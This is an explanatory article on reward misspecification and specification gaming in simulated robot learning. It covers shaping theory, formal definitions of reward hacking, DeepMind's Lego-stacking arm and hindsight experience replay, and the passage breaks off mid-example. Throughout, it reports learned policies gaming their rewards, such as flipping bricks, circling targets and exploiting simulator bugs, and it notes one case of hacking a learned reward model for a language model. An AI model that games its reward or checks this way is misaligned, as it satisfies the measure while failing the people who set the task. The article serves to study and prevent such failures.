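# Specification gaming and reward misspecification in simulated robotics

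## Reward functions in simulated robotics and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts according to a *policy*, a learned rule that picks its next action from what it observes. A *reward function*, usually a few lines of code, scores each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total score. Roboticists do much of this training in a physics simulator, a program that computes how joints and objects move and make contact, because failures there don't damage real hardware and many simulated robots can be trained at once.

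The reward is the learning algorithm's only measure of success. If the reward function differs from what its designers wanted, training can produce a robot that scores well but does the wrong thing. Engineers call the mismatch *reward misspecification* and the resulting behaviour *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*.

### The training loop

The simulator's *state* at any moment consists of the angle and speed of every joint and the position, orientation and velocity of every object. The policy takes as input the state, or the part of it that the robot's sensors would show, and outputs an *action*, such as a torque for each motor. The simulator then computes the state a fraction of a second later, the reward function computes a number from the state and action, and the cycle repeats. One recorded attempt at the task is called a *rollout*.

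The numbers from a rollout still have to become a single score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the standard one, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because the policy and the simulator can both involve chance, training tries to increase the average of G over many rollouts, called the *expected return* J(π) of a policy π. The designers' wishes affect training only through the reward function and the simulated world they build.

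### Lifting a block

Take an arm at a table with one block on it. The designers want the arm to lift the block.

The designers' *intended outcome* is that the block ends up between the fingers, off the table and steady, with the table still standing and no motor overheating. They never write most of this down. To count successes, they write a *success test*, a yes-or-no check on the simulator's state. Here it checks whether the centre of the block is at least 10 cm above its starting height when the rollout ends. To train the policy, they write a reward function, which returns a number at every step. Any two of these three can fail to match. For example, an arm that bats the block upwards, so that it happens to be in the air at the last step, passes the test without achieving the intended outcome. An arm can also collect plenty of reward without ever passing the test.

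The simplest reward function is a *sparse reward* that returns 1 when the success test passes and 0 otherwise. It leaves little room for the reward and the test to differ, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the joints more or less at random, and random motion almost never closes two fingers around a block and raises it. Every rollout then returns zero, so the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce.

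A *shaped* (or *dense*) *reward* also pays for steps towards the goal. For the block it might be, at each step,

reward = −(distance from gripper to block) + 5 × (height of block above its start),

with both lengths in metres. Now a random twitch that brings the gripper a centimetre closer scores better than one that doesn't, and the policy can improve from the first minutes of training. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, describe both sides of the bargain: good shaping can make learning much faster, and naive shaping can conflict with the desired behaviour and produce erratic motion.

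The way a reward function combines its terms also affects which behavior it rewards. A tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim trains a small wheeled robot to drive in a commanded direction. Its first reward adds the robot's forward speed to a measure of how well the robot faces that direction. Adding the terms works like a logical "or", so the robot can get reward by driving fast in any direction. The tutorial then multiplies the terms, which works like "and", so speed is rewarded only when the alignment term is not zero. But a robot that faces exactly the wrong way and reverses still gets a positive reward, because both terms are negative. It travels in the commanded direction, but backwards. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the designers intended, which the code doesn't specify.

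### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

In the classic example of shaping going wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. Their first experiments, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded the cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

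In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so moving back and forth nets 1 point per round trip. With no discounting and no limit on the number of moves, repeating this indefinitely earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

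Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper on which the slides are based, found the form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, a score attached to every state, higher for states that look more promising. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The policy earns the (discounted) rise in potential and pays for any fall. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up like this:

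[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate state appears in the sum twice, with opposite signs and the same discount, so these terms cancel and only the first and last states remain. A detour or loop therefore earns nothing in itself.

In the block example, let Φ be minus the distance from gripper to block in centimetres, and let γ = 1. Moving from 10 cm to 4 cm earns −4 − (−10) = 6, and moving back earns −10 − (−4) = −6, so the round trip earns nothing. If a bonus instead gives 6 for the approach and subtracts nothing for the retreat, the arm earns 6 per cycle, or 60 after ten, and can keep collecting reward this way until the rollout ends. With discounting, the rewards no longer cancel completely, but the round trip still gives no advantage. At γ = 0.99, it takes two steps and earns about 0.2, exactly what the arm would have earned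 by staying at 10 cm for two steps.

Why this protects the best policy takes only one more step, which Klassen's slides work through. Write Q(s, a) for the return that a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Under potential-based shaping the new value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted amount depends on the state and not on the action, so the action that was best in a state is still best there. The same subtraction applies to every policy, good or bad, and so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. (Without discounting the proof also needs an end state that every policy eventually reaches, and a potential of zero there.)

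Ng and colleagues also showed the converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, any addition without the potential form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lacked this form and explained how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

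Potential-based shaping gives the learner a hint about where to look first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that uses the potential as its initial value estimates.

This guarantee has two limits that matter for robots. First, it is relative to the underlying reward, so if that reward is wrong, shaping leads to the same wrong optimum sooner. Second, much everyday shaping does not have the potential form. The block reward above gives the robot minus the distance at every step, whereas the theorem calls for a reward based on the *change* in distance. The two look alike in code, but the first keeps rewarding or penalizing the robot for where it is, so it can change which behaviour is best.

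### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had gathered around 60 cases. In their manipulation example, an arm flipped a Lego brick over when its designers wanted the brick stacked. In another case, a racing boat in a computer game was rewarded for hitting targets along the course, so it circled the same targets and never finished the race. This is the same failure as in the bicycle example, and Krakovna and colleagues explain it with the same theorem.

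They also point out that whether such behaviour is a fault depends on what one is testing. If the aim is to compare learning algorithms, a policy that exploits a loophole is a good sign, because the algorithm found more reward. Someone who wants bricks stacked would see a fault and should look for the cause in the specification. They define the specification broadly to include the simulated environment as well as the reward function, so a policy that exploits a physics bug also counts as gaming.

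*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts mistakes in reward functions into three kinds. It calls the reward used in training the *proxy* and compares it with a *true reward*, a second formula that represents what the designers want. The paper's illustrations come from road traffic, but each kind of mistake has a simple counterpart in the example of the block on the table.

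In *misweighting*, the proxy and true rewards contain the same terms but weight them differently. Suppose the designers add a penalty for motor effort to the block reward. Holding the block 10 cm up earns 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per step. If the effort penalty for holding it is 0.6 per step higher than for hovering beside it, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward leaves the block where it is.

An *ontological* misspecification uses the wrong concept to define the reward. For example, designers who want a robot to grasp a block might reward it for having its fingers closed within a centimetre of the block. The robot can earn that reward without grasping the block, by closing its fingers beside it or resting them on top.

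The third kind is an error of *scope*, in which the reward measures the right quantity over too small a region or too short a time. A designer who wants a gentle robot might penalise contact forces only at the fingertips, where the simulated sensors are, and get an arm that shoves things aside with its forearm.

### More capable policies, worse outcomes

Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies in four simulated environments, none of which is a manipulation task: cars merging on a highway, a government responding to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by two to four orders of magnitude in parameter count, but also varied training time, the precision of the available actions and the quality of the observations.

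More capable policies often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In one traffic experiment, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the controlled car merge from the ramp, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but those stuck on the ramp never finished their commute. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, a shift Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. Tests on only the smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

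In five of the nine cases, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward, and four of those five showed such a jump. In Riverraid, one of the other four cases, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better, survived longer and scored more points. The true reward fell with one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only proxy with the wrong scope. Nine proxies are too few to rank the kinds, and the researchers built them by hand to be wrong. For robot arms, the finding is best taken as a warning with a plausible mechanism. A policy with finer control can reach states that a clumsier one cannot, including states where the reward formula fails.

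Checking that proxy and true reward rise and fall together in sample rollouts is not a reliable safeguard. In the same paper, Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 rollouts per policy and found that it was positive, often strongly, in most of the cases where the true reward later declined.

### When is a reward hackable?

All this leaves open what exactly it takes for a reward to be safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues offered the first formal answer. Two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

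J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and an increase in the proxy reward never comes with a decrease in the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot and three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes scores two options equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse option higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), while the owner would prefer the two rooms. Giving every room the same reward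 can also go wrong. Rewarding each room with 1 point is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The robot in that example either cleans a room or doesn't, but policies in general can randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same expected return. Expected return is the reward for each state and action times how often the policy visits it, summed over all states and actions. Each reward function is therefore a tilted plane over the space of possible visit counts. If two planes tilt in even slightly different directions, some step goes up on one and down on the other. Keeping only the policies that score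 well on the proxy doesn't help, because the planes still tilt differently over what is left. Potential-based shaping passes this test because it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, but hardly anything else a designer would write passes.

Skalse and colleagues' definition classifies nearly every reward function as hackable, which limits its use to engineers, and they say it is arguably too strict. It gives a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward the same weight as one with high proxy reward and low true reward, though training on the proxy would rarely find the first kind. They also stress that a hackable reward function is far from certain to be hacked.

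Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, loosen the definition by introducing a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers have in mind when they write the reward. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so a merely mediocre result does not count. The correlation requirement also excludes trivial cases, such as training on the negative of the true reward. The definition fits the correlations that Pan and colleagues had measured, because a proxy can track the true reward closely in the states the base policy visits but stop doing so in the states that training leads to.

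In the merging-traffic simulation, the human-like base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands), and a policy trained without constraint on average speed fell to −57.38. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty, subtracted from the reward, that grows as the states and actions the policy visits diverge from those of the base policy. The penalty is smaller when average speed correlates more strongly with the true reward. With the best penalty setting, the true reward rose to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

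Later papers build on this version. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it as a less strict alternative to the 2022 definition. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. They report better worst-case returns than the earlier method.

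The definition does not work well for an arm that learns from scratch. Its natural base policy is random motion, which never lifts the block. If the true reward is the sparse one, the base policy scores zero and no policy can score lower, so nothing the arm does could count as hacking. The correlation is also undefined, because a reward that is always zero has no variation. The definition becomes usable once the designers have a half-competent policy to start from, such as one that imitates human demonstrations. Even then, the remedy holds the robot close to what the demonstrator already did. For robots that start from nothing, the informal definition from Krakovna and colleagues remains more useful.

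### Four reasons a robot may fail

A robot arm that hovers beside a block after a day of training and never lifts it has failed its task, but it has not necessarily gamed its reward function.

A policy may fail because it never found the behavior that the reward function correctly favors. This often happens with sparse rewards, where exploration can be too weak. Shaped rewards can hide the same problem, because a policy may settle on the first behavior that earns any reward. One can check by scripting a successful lift by hand and computing its return under the same reward function. With the block reward given earlier, hovering right at the block earns about 0 per step, and holding it 10 cm up earns about 0.5. Lifting earns more, so an arm that hovers has failed to discover lifting and needs more exploration or a demonstration.

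If the scripted lift scores worse than the hover, as it does with the heavy effort penalty, the reward is wrong. More training or a better algorithm will only make the arm hover more reliably.

Some simulated robots earn reward exactly as the formula specifies, but with a motion no physical robot could make. In these cases the simulator is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Pan and colleagues found that some of their Riverraid policies used a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, which let it survive without shooting. A designer can patch the bug or rule out the motion in the reward, but has to notice the problem first, and the reward curve will look very good until then.

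Last, *the judge may be wrong*. The judge decides whether the task is done, and may be a success test, a person watching a video, or a neural network trained on such a person's verdicts. A careless success test counts it as a success when the arm bats the block into the air at the final step. Learned judges can be exploited too. In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large learned reward model in place of the true reward, and found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack it too. Such errors are the hardest to detect from within the training run, because detecting them would require a correct judge. If engineers train the reward function on the judge's verdicts, the reward will contain the same errors.

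## A robot arm told to stack Lego bricks

The arm that flipped a Lego brick was part of an experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted an arm to learn to pick up one brick and stack it on another, with so little practice that the same training might one day run on real hardware. Most of the paper is about the learning algorithm. The flip appears in part of one sentence, in a list of three things that went wrong while the researchers were writing the reward function.

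### The arm, the bricks and the clock

The simulated arm closely matches a Jaco, a commercial arm made by Kinova, which the researchers had in their laboratory. It has nine degrees of freedom, six in the joints of the arm and three in the fingers, and the policy sets the speed of all nine at each step. The policy receives the angle and speed of every joint, the position and orientation of two Duplo bricks, and the distance from each brick to the *pinch point*, roughly where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. Each rollout has 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, so the arm has 7.5 seconds to reach, grasp, lift, align and stack.

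In this experiment, the arm receives a reward at every step for as long as a condition holds. A rollout lasts 150 steps even if the arm finishes early, so an arm that stacks the bricks after 40 steps keeps collecting the stacking reward for the other 110. Popov and colleagues regard a policy as robust when its average return is above 100.

The researchers first trained the two halves of the task separately, each with a sparse reward of 1. In one half, the brick started on the table and the arm had to lift it 3 cm. In the other, the brick started in the gripper and the arm had to stack it. Random motion succeeds at each half often enough for learning to begin, but the algorithm made a large difference. They started from Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate the return from those actions. The original version adjusts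 the networks once per simulated step, and after a million steps it had made no visible progress on stacking. With 40 adjustments per step, the first successful stacking policies appeared after 200,000 steps, so fixing the earlier failure did not require changing the reward function.

### Four rewards for one task

The researchers compared the sparse reward with three shaped rewards on the whole task. Each of the four is a list of conditions. At each step, the simulator checks the conditions in order and gives the reward for the first one that holds.

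| First condition that holds | Sparse | Grasp | Reach and grasp | Full composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first brick sits on the second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| The pinch point is in a box around the first brick | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.125 |
| *What the arm learned* | nothing | to grasp, slowly | to grasp, sooner | the whole task |

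The ranges in the last column come from two smooth distance terms of the form 1 − tanh²(w·d), where d is a distance and w sets the scale. Each term is 1 when the distance is zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. One rewards the hand for approaching the first brick, and the other rewards it for bringing the lifted brick closer to its place on top of the second.

The last row shows the effect of each addition when every rollout started with both bricks on the table. A reward for grasping was something the arm could find by chance, but doing so took a long time. Adding a reward for reaching brought it to the brick much sooner, but learning then stopped, because a brick raised 3 cm earned 0.25 wherever it was and moving it towards the other one added nothing. The full composite reward also rewards that movement, and with it the arm learned the task from scratch in under 10 million steps,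 which the researchers convert to less than 10 hours of practice on 16 robots. In 1,000 rollouts from random starting positions, trained policies lifted the brick 99.2% of the time and completed the whole task 95.5% of the time.

The arm did end up stacking bricks, though accounts of this case tend to leave that out. Popov and colleagues still warn that in a complex task, a small mistake in a shaped reward can make learning fail completely. They list three failures from their own drafts of the reward, with video examples but no figures for how often each occurred.

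### A grasp that cannot stack

In the first failure, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to a grasp unsuitable for stacking. The grasp reward depends only on whether the brick's height passes a threshold, so a hand with a finger wrapped under the brick receives the same 0.25 as one holding it by the sides. The finger later gets in the way of stacking.

Popov and colleagues point out that stacking depends critically on having picked up the brick in a sensible way. Rewarding each subtask separately removes this dependency from the reward. The arm learns to pick up the brick before it has ever experienced stacking, so it can learn a grip that makes stacking difficult. To correct the grip, it would then have to put the brick down, give up a steady reward and start again.

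### An arm that will not let the brick go

In the second failure, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the grasp reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The paper doesn't explain this gap, but the height test may have caused it. If the stacked brick sits below the 3 cm line, lowering it into place ends the grasp reward just before the stack test passes.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose that the arm has just lifted the brick, 100 steps remain, and the reward is the one in the "Grasp" column. Holding the brick to the end earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. Stacking it takes 10 steps in which neither condition holds, and then pays 1.0 for each of the remaining 90 steps, so a stack that works earns 90. Suppose also that a failed attempt earns nothing, because the brick tumbles away and the arm doesn't recover it. If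 attempts succeed with probability *p*, trying earns 90*p* on average, and it beats holding only if

90*p* > 25, or *p* > 0.28 (roughly).

An arm that has only just learned to grasp will succeed in well under 28% of its attempts to stack. These attempts lower its average return, so training steers it away from them, and it never gets the practice it needs to stack well. Yet an arm that could stack reliably would earn more than three times as much as one that only holds a brick.

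The fixed length of the rollout makes stacking harder to learn for a clumsy policy, which tends to grasp the brick late, when holding it is most attractive. With 20 steps left, holding earns 5 and a successful stack earns 10, so an attempt must succeed half the time to match holding. With 13 steps left, holding earns 3.25 and even a guaranteed stack earns only 3.

On these assumptions, the full composite reward increases the reward for holding a brick even further. The arm earns almost 0.5 per step for holding it right beside its place, which doubles the break-even probability to about 56%. But by then the smooth term has brought the brick so close to the stack that a small random movement may complete it, so *p* is much higher. In the experiment, the higher *p* evidently outweighed the larger reward for holding. Potential-based shaping would have avoided this trade-off.

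### The flip

In the third and best-known failure, the arm turned the brick over because the simulator computed the grasp reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

A brick's height depends on which point on it the designer chooses to measure. Turning the brick over barely changes the height of its centre, but it raises the underside from table level to the brick's full height. If the reward uses the underside and that height is above the threshold, the arm receives 0.25 per step without holding the brick. Turning the brick over takes one push in the right place, whereas lifting it requires the fingers to close on both sides and keep their grip.

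Under the grasp condition in their published table of rewards, the researchers wrote that a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The flip violated this assumption. The researchers wanted to know whether the hand had the brick, but they rewarded height because the simulator already provided it and the two went together in every situation they had pictured. In the terms of Pan and colleagues, this is an ontological error, a reward defined on the wrong concept. Choosing a better point on the brick makes the assumption true again for this brick on this table, but the reward still measures height instead of grasping.

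Some later stacking rewards depend directly on whether the arm has grasped the object. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a paper on stacking objects of many shapes, multiplies two terms in its reward for lifting. One increases as the object rises from a height of 5.5 cm to 10 cm, and the other reaches its full value only when a sensor registers a grasp. A brick lying upside down on the table would earn little or no lifting reward.

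### Was the reward wrong, or the learner stuck?

Krakovna and colleagues attribute behaviour like the flip to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". That is only partly right here, because the best policy under the faulty reward was still to stack the bricks, and the arm hadn't learned it. Every reward in the table gives 1.0 per step for a finished stack. A flipped brick gets 0.25, the same as a held one, so a scripted stack would score far higher than the flip.

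Stacking was also the better policy in the cases of the holding arm and the awkward grasp, but the arm learned a worse one. The flip differs because it leaves the arm further from stacking than when it started. A shaping reward helps if it is given for a step toward the goal. Holding a brick in the air is such a step, but turning the brick upside down is a step away, and the arm learned to do it because of a reward that was meant to help.

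The flip would be purely a case of a wrong reward if it happened when the researchers trained grasping as a separate task. In that task, the arm earned reward only for passing the height test, so nothing in the reward made lifting the brick better than turning it over. The paper says only that the failures came up during the design of the reward components, so the flip may or may not have happened in the grasping task.

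### How the story changed in the retelling

Most people know the case from the 2020 blog post by Krakovna and colleagues, which describes the reward as "the height of the bottom face of the red block" when the arm is not touching the block. Read literally, this means the reward increases continuously with height.

A reader of a reposted copy noticed that this description didn't fit the behaviour. If the reward grew with height, the arm should have put the brick upside down on top of the other one, where its underside would be even higher. Krakovna replied in the comments that the reward was a fixed bonus for getting the brick's bottom face more than 3 cm up. Stacking the brick upside down would have been a harder way to get the same reward. Krakovna promised to correct the description in a later version, but DeepMind's page still has the original wording.

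The correction agrees with the published formula, which compares one height with one threshold and has no condition about touching. It also identifies which point on the brick was the wrong one, which Popov and colleagues never do in their 2017 paper.

The two versions call for different fixes. An engineer might have considered capping a reward that grew with height, but the actual reward was capped from the start and the arm still flipped the brick. The flaw was in what the simulator measured, so changing the size of the reward would not have fixed it.

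Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification of a stacked brick, in which its top face is above its bottom face and its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue one. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these criteria, and the stack test that Popov and colleagues published does miss one. It checks whether the centre of the first brick lies within a small box just above the second, but it doesn't check which way up the brick is or require the hand to let go. An upside-down brick would pass if its centre fell inside the box, and so would one that the fingers were still holding there. Popov and colleagues don't report that any arm exploited this, and an upright stack may have been easier to learn. A later project on real robots did require the gripper to let go. In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward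 for the main task is non-zero only if the object is in place and the gripper is at least 10 cm away from it.

### Starting near the end

Popov and colleagues considered shaping error-prone and noted that on a real robot it may need measurements that are hard to get, such as the exact position of each brick. As an alternative, they kept the same reward and changed where the rollouts begin.

In a first version, some rollouts started with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. All three shaped rewards gave better results. Even the simple grasp reward, which had taught the arm only to grasp, produced some policies that did the whole task. This supports the diagnosis that the learner had been stuck, because the reward formula was the same and only the arm's experience had changed. An arm that regularly starts with a brick in its gripper has only stacking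 left to practice, and its success rate can rise until trying to stack earns more reward than not trying.

The arm still learned nothing from the sparse reward under this scheme, probably because the two kinds of starting state are too far apart. The arm may discover how to stack a brick it already holds, but when the brick starts on the table, it still has to reach, grasp and lift without any signal that it is making progress.

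The second version removed that distance. For each rollout, the researchers took a controller that could already do the task, let it run for a random number of steps, and then handed over to the learner. The learner sometimes started with the brick almost in place, sometimes with the hand on its way to the table, and sometimes anywhere in between. Even a poor policy sometimes succeeds by accident from the last few steps of the task. Once it succeeds regularly from there, it can learn from slightly earlier starts, which lead to states it can already handle, and so on back to the beginning.

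With these starts, the sparse reward was enough. Every training run produced a robust policy within 1 million steps, about a tenth of what the full composite reward had needed from ordinary starts. This took less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. There were no intermediate rewards left, so holding or flipping the brick gave no reward by itself.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because somebody has to supply the successful trajectories. Popov and colleagues used a pre-trained controller, and the million steps don't include its training. They suggest a human demonstrator as another source. Without either, a designer may still need a shaped reward to train the first controller. The method also depends on the stack test being right, since the arm is now trained only on that test.

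### How experts write rewards

Popov and colleagues drafted a reward, watched what the arm did and revised it, which is the usual method. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same practice in self-driving research. Researchers described how they had designed the rewards for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably.

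Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities and all had some training in reinforcement learning; 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent on a grid of 4 × 4 squares (6 × 6 for the first 12 people) with food in one corner and water in another. The task was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The agent could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

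A computer can work out the best policy for any reward function in a world this small, so researchers can tell a wrong reward from a learner that got stuck. Nobody can do this with certainty for the Lego arm. Booth and colleagues called a submission valid if the best policy for its reward did as well as the best policy for the plain sparse reward, wherever the food and water were. By this standard, 53% of the experts submitted an invalid reward. 83% of the submissions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. A participant who tested only the easier layouts would not have seen these failures.

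One invalid submission closely resembles the arm that keeps holding its brick. The participant assigned a reward of 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, which seemed tolerable, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 to being both. This ranking is sensible, but the agent adds up its reward over 200 steps. The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which yields 0.3 on most steps, because walking to the food risks thirst and its penalties.

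Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. In their transcripts, 83% of the experts judged how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could have learned from the sparse reward.

They also found a less obvious problem, which they call *overfitting*, where a reward function that works with one learning algorithm can fail with another. Among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned from them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again.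 The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. The values 0.125, 0.25 and 1.0 in the Lego reward may likewise have worked partly because of the algorithm Popov and colleagues used, and a different algorithm might have got stuck somewhere else.

A grid task with four reward values is very different from controlling an arm with nine moving parts, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single task, whose true measure of success was known in advance. An hour is also a short time to design a reward. Still, the arm's reward required more than four decisions, including the choice of a point on a brick, and its designers could not compute the best policy to check their work against.

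In a later study with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a single score between −1 and 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. The researchers then trained agents on the finished reward functions. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average when the participant had seen the score, and in 20% when the participant had not.

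The groups are very small. Muslimani and colleagues report a spread for the five people without the score that is about what would result if one reward function had worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. The work was slow for both groups, which averaged 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how researchers have since handed much of this loop of drafting, training and revising, which they jokingly call "graduate student descent", to language models.

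## Pushing and sliding objects with a success-only reward

The Lego arm learned from a sparse reward only when its rollouts started partway through the task, and creating those starts required a controller that could already stack. In the same year, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI published *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which describes a method that needs no such controller. They used it to train a simulated arm to push, slide and lift objects. They also tried shaped rewards on the same three tasks, so the paper is one of the few that directly compare sparse and shaped rewards.

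### The Fetch tasks and their two rewards

The tasks use a simulated Fetch, a commercial robot with a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. In *pushing*, the robot must move a box to a target point on the table with its fingers locked together. In *sliding*, the target is beyond the arm's reach on a long, slippery table, so the robot must hit a puck with the right force for friction to stop it there. In *pick-and-place*, the target is in the air and the fingers can move. Each rollout has a new target, and the policy receives its position as an input.

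OpenAI released a version of these tasks for other researchers, which Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, describe. It has since become a standard test, and the documentation page Farama Foundation's *Push* gives both of its rewards. At each step, with *d* the distance in metres from the object to the target, they are

sparse reward = 0 if *d* < 0.05, and −1 otherwise;

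shaped reward = −*d*.

A rollout lasts 50 steps, or two seconds. Four invented pushing attempts show how differently the two formulas reward the same behaviour. In each, the box starts 20 cm from the target. If it moves, it moves steadily for 20 steps and then lies still for the remaining 30.

| What the arm does | Total sparse reward | Total shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never touches the box | −50 | −10 |
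| Knocks it the wrong way, to 30 cm from the target | −50 | −14 |
| Pushes it to 6 cm from the target | −50 | −4.3 |
| Pushes it onto the target | −15 | −1.9 |

The shaped reward ranks all four attempts in a sensible order. The sparse reward gives the first three the same score, and almost all of an untrained arm's attempts are like those three.

### Storing a failure as a success

Andrychowicz and colleagues first show the difficulty with a puzzle that involves no robot. The state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips one of them, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion rows, so a learner that tries actions at random only ever receives a reward of −1. Encouraging it to visit new states doesn't help, because there are too many of them. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits.

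Their remedy, *hindsight experience replay* (HER), uses the failed attempts for training. When an arm pushes a box to the wrong place, its actions are still an example of how to push a box to that place. HER works in four steps.

1. The arm attempts the task with some target, and the algorithm stores every step of the attempt in a memory, along with the target and the reward.
2. The algorithm picks a new target from the places the object actually reached. In the simplest version this is where the object ended up.
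3. It stores the same steps again with the new target in place of the old one, and recomputes each reward with the same success test.
4. It trains the policy on a random mixture of original and relabelled steps.

In a simple example, a box can move only along a ruler. It starts at 0 cm, the target is at 30 cm, and the arm pushes it to 12 cm.

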